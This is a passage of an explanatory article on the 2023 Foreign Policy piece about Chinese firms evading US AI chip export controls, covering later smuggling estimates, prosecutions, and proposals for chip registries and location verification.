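# "Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls": the 2023 article by Tim Fist, Lennart Heim and Jordan Schneider

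## What did the article argue?

*Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) is an article by Tim Fist, Lennart Heim and Jordan Schneider on how Chinese buyers were getting advanced computer chips that the United States had barred from sale to China, and how the US government could enforce the ban. The magazine *Foreign Policy* published it on 21 June 2023. Fist was then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Heim at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Schneider wrote the ChinaTalk newsletter and hosted its podcast; an early 2023 profile, BRINK News' *Jordan Schneider*, also lists him as an analyst at the Rhodium Group, a research firm, and a fellow at CNAS. ChinaTalk reprinted the full text on 11 July 2023 as Schneider, Fist and Heim's *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (2023).

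### The controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Its Entity List names companies and institutes that nobody may supply with controlled goods without a BIS license. The article calls these bodies "blacklisted". The list works only if sellers know who is really buying. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) cites a 2022 analysis which found that Chinese military units had obtained US-designed AI chips despite such controls, and gives this as part of the reason BIS later extended the controls to all of China.

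On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced rules requiring a license to export advanced AI chips to anyone in China, whether or not the buyer was on a restricted list. The rules also restricted equipment that China could use to make such chips itself. In the text of the rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the agency warned that the chips would help China modernize its military, including its weapons of mass destruction, and abuse human rights.

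These chips do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes thousands of them, wired together and running for weeks. The research firm TrendForce estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Reuters' *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (2023). Simulating a missile in flight or a nuclear explosion also takes a great deal of arithmetic that a computer can split up and do in parallel.

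BIS used two numbers to decide which chips to control, as SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars* sets out. The first is a score for computing power, which later rules call total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of trillions of operations the chip does per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The second is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters because a large model is spread over many of them. The rule applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and its successor, the H100, met both conditions.

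The controls applied only to chips that met both thresholds, so a maker could avoid the controls by missing one. Nvidia kept the A100's computing power, cut the exchange speed to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold the result in China as the A800, as described in *Where the Chips Fall* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Nvidia also made a Chinese version of the H100, the H800. SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of the two chips were shipped legally, and that they lost almost no performance in real AI work. The thresholds were also fixed, so as chips improved elsewhere, the best legal chip in China would fall further behind the best chip on the world market. Grunewald and Aird expected the widening gap to make smuggling more attractive every year.

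US export controls apply to chips made in other countries through foreign direct product rules, which Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists among the main parts of the October package. Under these rules, a product made abroad can fall under the controls if the factory uses US technology, software or equipment to make it. Nearly every advanced chip is made this way. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and the article counts a British firm, Graphcore, and a Chinese one, Biren, among the handful of companies whose chips fell within the controls.

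### Why the ban was leaking

Schneider and colleagues argued that a smuggler could plausibly move the thousands of advanced chips that a supercomputer needs, because the chips are small enough to fit in a shoebox and, unlike most goods with both civilian and military uses, are made in the millions. In practice the chips often travel inside heavy servers, but these are still cheap to ship. Grunewald and Aird assumed that a standard shipping container holds about 2,000 server-mounted chips, and sending a container by sea from Singapore to Shanghai cost about $500.

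The article next argued that BIS did most of its work before a sale, when it approved or refused an exporter's license application. This approach fails when the buyer named on the application is a shell company, a firm with little or no business of its own, set up to hide who is really buying. US officials had told CSIS researchers that the Russian and Chinese militaries could set up such a company in "mere days", while finding the smuggling afterwards could "take years, if it is uncovered at all".

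The controls were weaker than this account of licensing suggests. Grunewald and Aird note that in 2023 a seller needed no license to ship controlled chips to customers in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Vietnam. A shell company there only had to satisfy a distributor who wanted the sale, without review by a BIS official.

BIS was also poorly placed to look for chips after they had shipped. The article reports that BIS had only two enforcement staff in China, and that its analysts could not use US trade data to see where controlled goods were going, because the trade records and the control lists categorize products differently. Its budget had not grown as fast as the number of items it had to monitor.

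Chinese firms could also use advanced chips without smuggling them. The article argues that most Chinese technology companies used such chips remotely, by renting time on them in someone else's data center, rather than owning them. The October 2022 controls dealt with shipments, and renting was legal even for companies on the Entity List. American cloud providers had no official responsibility for what their customers did with the chips. Yet according to the article, it makes little practical difference to someone training a model whether a chip is in the next room or across the Pacific. It also says Nvidia was planning to offer more of its own cloud service in China.

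Fist, Heim and Schneider rejected a ban on renting chips to Chinese customers. They argued that these customers would turn to providers outside the United States, over whom Washington had, in their view, no workable means of control, and that the lost business would help Chinese cloud companies build up their own services. Rented chips are also easier to regulate. Once a chip has been exported, Washington can't easily find out who is using it, which is why they thought a blanket ban on exports made sense. A rented chip stays in an American data center, and its owner can screen customers and refuse some of them.

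Fist, Heim and Schneider took banking as their model. US rules require banks to identify their customers and report transactions that look criminal, and these rules affect banking far beyond America because so much of the world's money moves in dollars. They thought the United States and a few allies held a similar position in chips, since companies from these countries dominate chipmaking machines, advanced materials and design software.

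### The evidence from the press

The article takes its cases from news reports of the preceding six months and contains no original investigation of smuggling. Some of the cases are better evidence than others for the claim in its title.

The most alarming case was the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, a state institute that develops China's nuclear weapons and that the US blacklisted in 1997. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal found from procurement documents that the academy had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020. Data Center Dynamics' *China's nuclear weapons lab has bought US chips for years despite bans* adds, from the same investigation, that the academy bought from resellers in China and that at least 34 of its research papers over a decade referred to American semiconductors. Nuclear experts judged that at least seven of those papers related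 to maintaining the weapons stockpile.

But the chips were ordinary. TechSpot's *Chinese nuclear weapons institute uses Intel, Nvidia hardware despite US tech ban* identifies them as Intel Xeon Gold processors, which are standard in business servers, and Nvidia GeForce RTX graphics cards, which are best known to gamers. It names the shopping site Taobao among the sources. Much of the period also came before the October 2022 controls. The case therefore shows that a blacklisted buyer can get around the Entity List by buying within China, but it is weak evidence that anyone was smuggling the high-end AI chips those controls covered.

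SenseTime, which makes facial recognition software, and iFlytek, which makes voice recognition software, are more relevant cases. The United States put both on the Entity List in 2019. In March 2023 the Financial Times, citing three senior employees, reported that SenseTime had used intermediaries to buy banned components from the United States, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*. Two iFlytek employees told the paper that their company was renting A100s. According to ForkLog's *Media: Chinese AI firms sidestep export controls via cloud computing*, renting was expensive, but the employees considered long-term use as good as ownership. *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get U.S. Chips*, another summary of the story, includes SenseTime's response that it complied with international trade standards. It also cites an executive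 at a cloud provider in Shenzhen who said that many customers approached the firm through shell companies.

Schneider and colleagues cited iFlytek's rentals to lead into a proposal about American cloud providers, but some of the renting described in that report was between Chinese companies. One of the rental firms was AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai company founded by former employees of Nvidia and Alibaba's cloud arm, which charged $10 an hour for eight A100s.

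The evidence on small traders was a Reuters investigation published the day before the article. Ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China told Reuters they could easily get small numbers of A100s. Two in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market wanted $20,000 per chip, about double the usual price. The vendors bought surplus stock left over from Nvidia's large shipments to American firms, or imported chips through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Their customers were mostly app developers, startups, researchers and gamers, and a university department in Hong Kong had bought four chips. Only one of the ten vendors could offer H100s, and Reuters could not estimate the total number of chips entering China. The investigation is good evidence that chips were being smuggled in, but it doesn't show that anyone had built a supercomputer from them.

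The article says that 40,000 to 50,000 of these chips "are already in China". This comes directly after the point about small businesses smuggling chips through neighboring countries, so it is easy to misread as a count of smuggled chips, but it includes all the chips in China, however they got there. Grunewald and Aird thought that most had arrived legally before the ban. They cite a report of 26 May 2023 on the Chinese trade site ijiwei, which gives the same range as an estimate of all the A100s in the country. Two months earlier Yin Qi, the head of the AI company Megvii, had given a figure of about 40,000 to Caixin's *China's AI Charge Part 3* (2023) while complaining of a shortage. Grunewald and Aird also found a rival estimate of 200,000, so the total was uncertain. Their own guess for chips smuggled in during 2023 was in the hundreds, with a range from 25 to 5,000. Smuggling later grew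 far larger, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved computing power equal to 660,000 H100s.

Smuggling was limited in 2023, probably because large companies had a lawful alternative. Tencent and Alibaba were buying A800s and H800s in quantity, and Grunewald and Aird guessed that smuggling would almost have vanished if Nvidia had made enough of these chips to meet Chinese demand. The article mentions neither chip, though the threshold that allowed their sale was arguably the widest gap in the controls in the summer of 2023.

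The article gives little space to overseas companies. It covers shell companies that buy chips to send on to China, and it has one sentence on Chinese cloud providers with data centers abroad, suggesting that the US could put conditions on the chips it lets them buy if they would not cooperate in screening customers. This is in tension with the earlier claim that Washington had no viable way to control foreign cloud services. The article does not discuss the simpler arrangement in which a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary buys chips openly, keeps them outside China and lets the parent use them from home. CSIS later named subsidiaries abroad as a gap in the 2022 rules. The omission matters more now, since Schneider, in *ChinaTalk* in November 2026, put the cloud loophole's share of China's AI computing power at two-fifths.

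### The four proposals

Schneider and colleagues asked the US government to do four things:

1. Set up a chip registry, in which sellers record each controlled chip with BIS by its unique ID and report resales and losses, and check a random sample of owners: 5,000 inspections a year, at a cost of less than $5 million, would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips by the thousand.
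2. Require cloud providers to run "Know Your Customer" (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and what risk it poses, on anyone renting controlled chips in large quantities, with the strictest screening for those who want thousands at once.
3. Give BIS more money and better technology, along the lines of a CSIS recommendation for an extra $44.6 million a year.
4. Share information and coordinate enforcement with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, India and South Korea.

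## How large did smuggling become, and why did enforcement miss it?

Estimates of chip smuggling into China have risen from hundreds of chips in 2023 to hundreds of thousands since. Fist worked on the first two of the three main estimates. In October 2023, he and Erich Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of controlled chips that year, or perhaps the low thousands. They expected larger operations to follow. That same month, the US government gave buyers a reason to start them by extending the controls to the A800 and H800, which had been the legal alternative for large Chinese companies.

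### How researchers made the estimates

The second estimate came in June 2025, in CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. Fist and Grunewald estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They started from reported cases and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with new random values for the uncertain inputs. The simulation covered two routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in a third country and send them on to China. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad, buy large numbers of chips directly from server builders or chipmakers, and send only some of them to China. There was little data for one input, the number of these cloud companies.

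As a rough check, Fist and Grunewald searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but Fist and Grunewald called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

The third estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), combines two methods. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both points.

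For its first method, Epoch AI compiled indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 about chips that had gone missing or had allegedly gone to China. These chips total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power in units of one Nvidia H100. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the total. Epoch AI then lowered the figure, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it by much more to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that a quarter of smuggling is detected, so for every known chip, about four were smuggled. Nobody knows the detection rate for chips, so the guess is based on the rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). At a rate of 10 percent, the bottom of the range, the multiple would be ten. This method gives a median of about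 530,000 H100-equivalents.

At the Chinese end, the group multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed roughly 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for April to July 2025, when the US was also blocking sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips reached China in those months, almost $400 million of it through one seller. With an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors and arrange their own smuggling, this method gives a median of about 700,000.

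Together, the two methods give a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would supply most of it. The rough agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because both ranges are very wide, both methods use several of the same reported deals, and many of the assumptions about vendors come from the CNAS work.

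The first two estimates (hundreds and 140,000) each cover a single year, while the third (660,000) is a running total, so the three don't form a series. The units also differ. Epoch AI counts one B200, a newer Nvidia chip, as about two and a half H100s, and one A100 as about a third of an H100. A shift toward newer chips therefore raises the total even if smugglers move the same number. The table below compares medians in the same units. It includes an estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, who projected Fist and Grunewald's 2024 figure forward.

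| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates are fairly close on the number of chips but further apart on computing power, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips were newer models. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled. The totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

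### Trade and procurement records

Two studies from September 2026 use a different kind of record. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A gap like this would appear if smugglers hid the destination from Malaysian customs but declared the servers openly in China, where they would have little reason to hide them because selling such chips is legal. Customs figures from two countries can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, and Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. Some of the missing servers may also belong to cases already in its database, so the full gap of roughly $3 billion can't simply be added to the earlier estimate.

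C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, found far smaller amounts but better evidence of who ends up with the chips. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry. C4ADS also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their value is less than half a percent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. But C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly mentioned, and it thinks its totals almost certainly understate the flow.

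### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order servers as if for its own use. The servers allegedly went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company, and then to China.

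The $2.5 billion usually cited in this case is the amount the Southeast Asian company spent in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors' only figure for what reached China covers a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went there. Prosecutors also allege that most of the company's orders ended up in China, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth did.

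Super Micro audited its customer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department also carried out an inspection. Prosecutors say the defendants staged inventories to deceive both.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Reuters) to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but prosecutors have yet to prove that a Super Micro co-founder took part in it.

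### Megaspeed

The case against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is much less certain. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia cataloged the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. The gap of about 50,000 chips is a large part of the public case against Megaspeed. But those chips are not necessarily in China, and Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none. C4ADS found a web of owners who "may have ties" to China, which is not proof either.

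The US government has investigated Megaspeed since 2024. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the investigation in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be, and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

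The joint statement was partly a reply to the press. A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia stepped in (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*). The two departments complained of inaccurate reporting and described the investigation as ongoing, but did not discuss the lawyer.

On 23 November BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. In the final rule, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), BIS cites a "significant risk" that these companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. BIS can list a company based on a risk, and it does not claim in the rule that any diversion took place.

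Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls. It also says it cooperated with the American inspections and has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible count would largely settle whether the 50,000 chips are missing.

Singapore investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and released her. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said there was "no basis for further prosecution", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singapore is still investigating the company, but only for breaches of Singaporean law, so Wong's statement does not settle whether Megaspeed broke American law.

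### Why enforcement missed so much

Officials had suspicions in both cases long before the public heard of them. Commerce opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024, more than two years before the listing. According to Epoch AI, BIS also put a hold on shipments to Super Micro's customer in Southeast Asia well before the indictment. Part of the problem was that investigators acted slowly on their suspicions. Much other smuggling probably never came to their attention.

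Enforcement missed smuggling partly because a chip can pass through many companies. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server builders and distributors, which sell them to other companies that may resell them. According to CNAS, most of the Chinese sellers whom journalists interviewed said they worked with several distributors and used shell companies abroad. Each sale can look ordinary, and the illegal one may be three or four steps from the manufacturer.

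A seller usually checks the company that places the order and relies on that company to check the next buyer. Chipmakers also have much less experience with sensitive exports than arms manufacturers do, and they lose a sale whenever they refuse a customer. CNAS recommended that chipmakers and distributors tighten their own checks, require the same of any distributor they supply, and report to BIS what they have done.

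Better checks on customers would help, but the known cases show some of their limits. One broker told reporters about a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, which was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. CNAS and Epoch AI still count it among the reported cases of smuggling. Customer checks also offer little protection when people inside the selling company help with the deception. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that insiders helped prepare false records so that their colleagues would approve the sales.

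Criminal violations are also hard to prove, because the Export Control Reform Act makes breaking the controls a crime only if someone does it willfully. The regulations count awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid liability by deliberately ignoring the signs. But prosecutors have to prove the seller's state of mind. In the Super Micro case, they cite messages in which the defendants allegedly discussed where in China the servers should go. Without evidence like that, a distributor can say it believed its customer.

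American investigators also depend on foreign governments, which enforce their own laws rather than American export controls. In early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving $390 million of transactions and servers that the press linked to Nvidia chips.

BIS had little money to pursue such cases, and the 2023 article's complaint about its budget was still valid two years later. CNAS found that the agency's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new chip controls had given it far more to do. BIS had about $55 million a year for export enforcement, while smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three of the deals reported in the press. The agency's entire budget in 2025 was $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the Super Micro orders.

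For fiscal 2026 the White House asked Congress for $313 million, an increase of 64 percent. The extra $122 million was nearly three times the increase Fist, Heim and Schneider had wanted in 2023. CNAS urged Congress to grant the request and argued that the money would probably pay for itself, because several of the 2024 smuggling cases could each have led to a fine of more than $200 million.

Prosecutions have since become more common. The Commerce and Justice Departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. In early October 2026, prosecutors also charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, as Constantin reported. These cases may deter other smugglers, but prosecutors brought the largest of them months after the alleged shipments.

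### Did smuggling defeat the controls?

In June 2025 CNAS concluded that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the attempt to restrict China's access to advanced AI. There is good evidence for this. Of 22 notable models trained entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware is known, only two used Chinese chips. Nvidia's chips were also cheaper to rent in China than in the United States in September 2024, according to a Financial Times report that Fist and Grunewald cite. That would be unlikely during a severe shortage, at least for customers who needed only a few chips. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggling had increased China's computing power by about half by the end of 2025.

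The controls look more effective when China is compared with the rest of the world. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The median estimate of smuggling adds about 3 percentage points, and even the top of the range, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, would bring China's share to only about an eighth. The American company xAI alone had about as much computing power as the median estimate for all smuggled chips. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if they could easily get the chips legally.

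Smuggling on this scale has weakened the controls, but they still restrict at least the training of the largest models, where total computing power matters most. The October 2022 controls also had a military purpose, and a weapons laboratory can do useful work with far fewer chips. The universities and institutes that C4ADS identified bought their chips a few at a time through middlemen, and the controls probably did little more than inconvenience buyers like them.

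## Would a chip registry and random inspections work?

Fist, Heim and Schneider's main proposal for stopping smuggling was a chip registry with random inspections. They designed it to catch people who moved chips by the thousand, so it would have done little about universities that bought a few at a time. More than three years later, BIS does not appear to have set up a registry or a sampling program. The statistics behind the idea are sound, but they depend on inspections that smugglers can't fool. Fist has since turned to a technical alternative.

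### How the sampling would work

Once sellers had registered their chips and reported any that were resold, lost or destroyed, BIS would draw chip IDs at random and check that the registered owners still had those chips. Fist, Heim and Schneider pointed out that BIS already made such checks on larger items, such as the lithography machines used in chipmaking. BIS could never check millions of chips, but building a supercomputer from smuggled chips takes thousands of them, and a fairly small random sample would probably include at least one.

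Fist and Grunewald gave the mathematics four months later, in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). Suppose there are S controlled chips abroad, and smugglers have taken N of them. The chance that one random check misses all the smuggled chips is 1 − N/S, and the chance that n checks all miss them is that number multiplied by itself n times. If BIS wants to be confident to a level p that it would have found at least one, the chance of missing them all can be no more than 1 − p. Solving for n gives the number of inspections:

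n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 1 million controlled chips were abroad in 2023, and they treated 10,000 smuggled chips as large-scale smuggling. BIS would need about 230 inspections to be 90 percent confident of detecting smuggling on that scale, or about 460 a year to have the same confidence for every six-month period. If the number of chips abroad grew to 10 million, 10,000 smuggled ones would be harder to find, and BIS would need about 4,600 inspections a year. Fist and Grunewald's rule of thumb was to inspect one chip in every 2,000 each year.

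The original article gives a figure of 5,000 inspections a year, but not the assumed number of chips abroad or the number missing. The figure is close to the result for 10 million chips, but it would also fit a search for 1,000 smuggled chips among 1 million. The first two rows below use the paper's inputs, and the other two apply its formula to smaller smuggling operations.

| Controlled chips abroad | Smuggled chips to detect | Inspections per year |
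|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 460 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 million | 100 | 46,000 |

The last row matters because some military uses need few chips. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a submission to BIS that again recommended the registry and inspections, notes that tens to hundreds of controlled chips are enough to train a leading model for a specialized task such as image classification or robot navigation. Random sampling can't find such small diversions at a reasonable cost.

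### What it would cost

The article put the cost at less than $5 million a year and called its estimates conservative. Fist and Grunewald's later figure was $10 million to $12 million. The reason for the difference is unclear because the article doesn't break its figure down. Most of the later estimate is for staff: three people in a central office and one in each of 30 offices abroad, for a total of $9.9 million. Each inspection adds about $200, so raising the number from 500 a year to 5,000 would raise the total only from $10.9 million to $11.8 million. CNAS also suggested a pilot for less than $1 million, which would use some of BIS's existing capacity for end-use checks.

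BIS had little capacity for inspections. It made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021 across all controlled products, so even 500 chip inspections would have used half that capacity if inspectors had to visit each site.

Fist and Grunewald's cheaper option was to have owners mail in their chips. Every two weeks, BIS would notify the owners of randomly selected chips, who would send the chips at short notice to one of the 30 US Commercial Service offices abroad. Staff there would check each chip in under ten minutes and return it within a day or two. Data centers already replace failed chips, which Fist and Grunewald estimated at about 100 in every 2,000 each year, so removing one more for inspection would hardly disrupt them.

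### How smugglers could cheat

The formula works only if every inspection of a smuggled chip exposes it. If one in ten does, the first example needs about 2,300 inspections instead of 230 (a calculation not in the paper). BIS could probably afford the extra inspections, but they might not help, because an average of one in ten could mean that nine out of ten smuggling rings have a trick that always works. BIS would never catch those nine, however many chips it checked.

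The obvious way to cheat an inspection is to stage the site. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly put dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and stick them on again, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. An inspector who checked the serial numbers on those labels against a register might have found nothing wrong. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* likewise warns that non-working replica servers can pass an inspection while the real chips go elsewhere.

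Mail-in checks are a partial answer. Staff would plug each chip into a scanner to read its ID and use a high-resolution camera to look for tampering, so a dummy with a copied label would fail. They would also check the package receipt to see where the chip came from. In theory, the deadline would be short enough that only a chip already in the country could arrive on time. Fist and Grunewald assumed that getting a chip back from China in time would be too difficult or too easy to detect.

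That assumption looks doubtful, because a smuggler would rarely have to bring a chip back for inspection. In the first example, one chip in 100 is missing, so BIS's 460 inspections a year would cover only about five smuggled chips. The Chinese buyer would have to remove each one from a server and give it to a courier, who could fly to Southeast Asia within a day. That is a small nuisance for someone with 10,000 chips at stake. A deadline too short for a courier might also be too short for an honest owner whose chips are in somebody else's data center. Fist and Grunewald themselves called on-site inspection the "gold standard".

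The registry would have gaps too. BIS couldn't select a chip for inspection if nobody had registered it, including one that left the United States before the registry began. An unreported resale is less of a problem, because BIS would ask the last registered owner to explain where the chip went. An owner could hide a smuggled chip more easily by falsely reporting it as destroyed. If 5 percent of chips fail each year, owners of 1 million chips would have about 50,000 failed chips to report, five times the number of smuggled chips that the inspections are meant to detect. BIS would need some proof that those chips had failed.

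### Who lost the chip?

When the article appeared, nobody knew whether smugglers were moving thousands of chips, and a random sample could have helped answer that question. Estimates now run to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, so it would be much more useful for BIS to find out who lost a missing chip than to gather more evidence that large-scale smuggling exists.

A registry would help most when a chip is missing, because BIS would have the names of its last registered owner and everyone who owned it before. Fist and Grunewald proposed that BIS investigate these companies, visit the owner's premises and, if the owner might buy more chips, issue a temporary order blocking the purchases. A shell company may have closed by then, but the distributor that supplied it is probably still in business. One missing chip could be bad luck, but if chips kept disappearing from its customers, the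 distributor would find it much harder to say that it had believed what they told it.

Random sampling would also give a better estimate of the total number of smuggled chips. Existing estimates depend heavily on guesses about how much smuggling is detected, whereas the share of missing chips in a random sample directly estimates the share missing from the whole registry. If 1 percent were missing, 5,000 inspections would find about 50 missing chips, which would put the true share between roughly 0.7 and 1.3 percent. That is far more precise than any current estimate, though it again assumes that smugglers can't fool the inspectors.

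### Checking location from a distance

By June 2025, Fist and Grunewald had largely given up on manual inspections. CNAS judged them insufficient because smugglers could fool them easily, and because several small orders could be combined into one large cluster once the servers reached China. Instead of the full registry, Fist and Grunewald proposed a simpler rule requiring anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled chips to a foreign owner or location to notify BIS within a month. BIS could adopt this rule without more money or new legal powers. But smugglers could split their purchases to stay under the threshold, so the rule would miss some of the small orders that worried them.

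They wanted to replace most inspections with location verification, in which a chip gives evidence of where it is. GPS is unsuitable because its signals often can't get through data center walls and are easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading alternative. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal (usually called a ping), the chip replies with an authenticated identity, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

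Suppose a company says its chips are in Singapore. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers away, and light takes about 17 milliseconds to travel there and back. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, it can't be in Hong Kong. A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A smuggler can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer without faking its identity. For example, someone could extract the chip's secret key and put the key in a device near the landmark, which would then answer in the chip's place.

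*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, estimated that software-only location verification would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Chip designers could add it to existing chips through a firmware update, and it could check every chip repeatedly instead of one in 2,000 once a year. It would also reveal when a whole batch stopped responding.

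The most thorough public assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compared several methods and found that pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads, were the most robust and feasible. It rated pings above mail-in and video inspections. But it described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and said that location checks had "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention. It concluded that location checks are valuable because they produce leads and make smuggling more expensive.

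CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to show that a chip is in the right building. A chip that stops responding may be in China, broken, or disconnected from the network, and someone has to go and find out which. The system also can't do much about chips that reached China before it existed, because their owners have no reason to install the update.

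Location verification still requires a registry. If a chip is found in Thailand, BIS can tell whether something is wrong only if it knows where the chip was supposed to be. CSET therefore recommends that a single body track each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. This is in effect the 2023 article's registry, with location pings replacing most of the inspections.

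### The Chip Security Act

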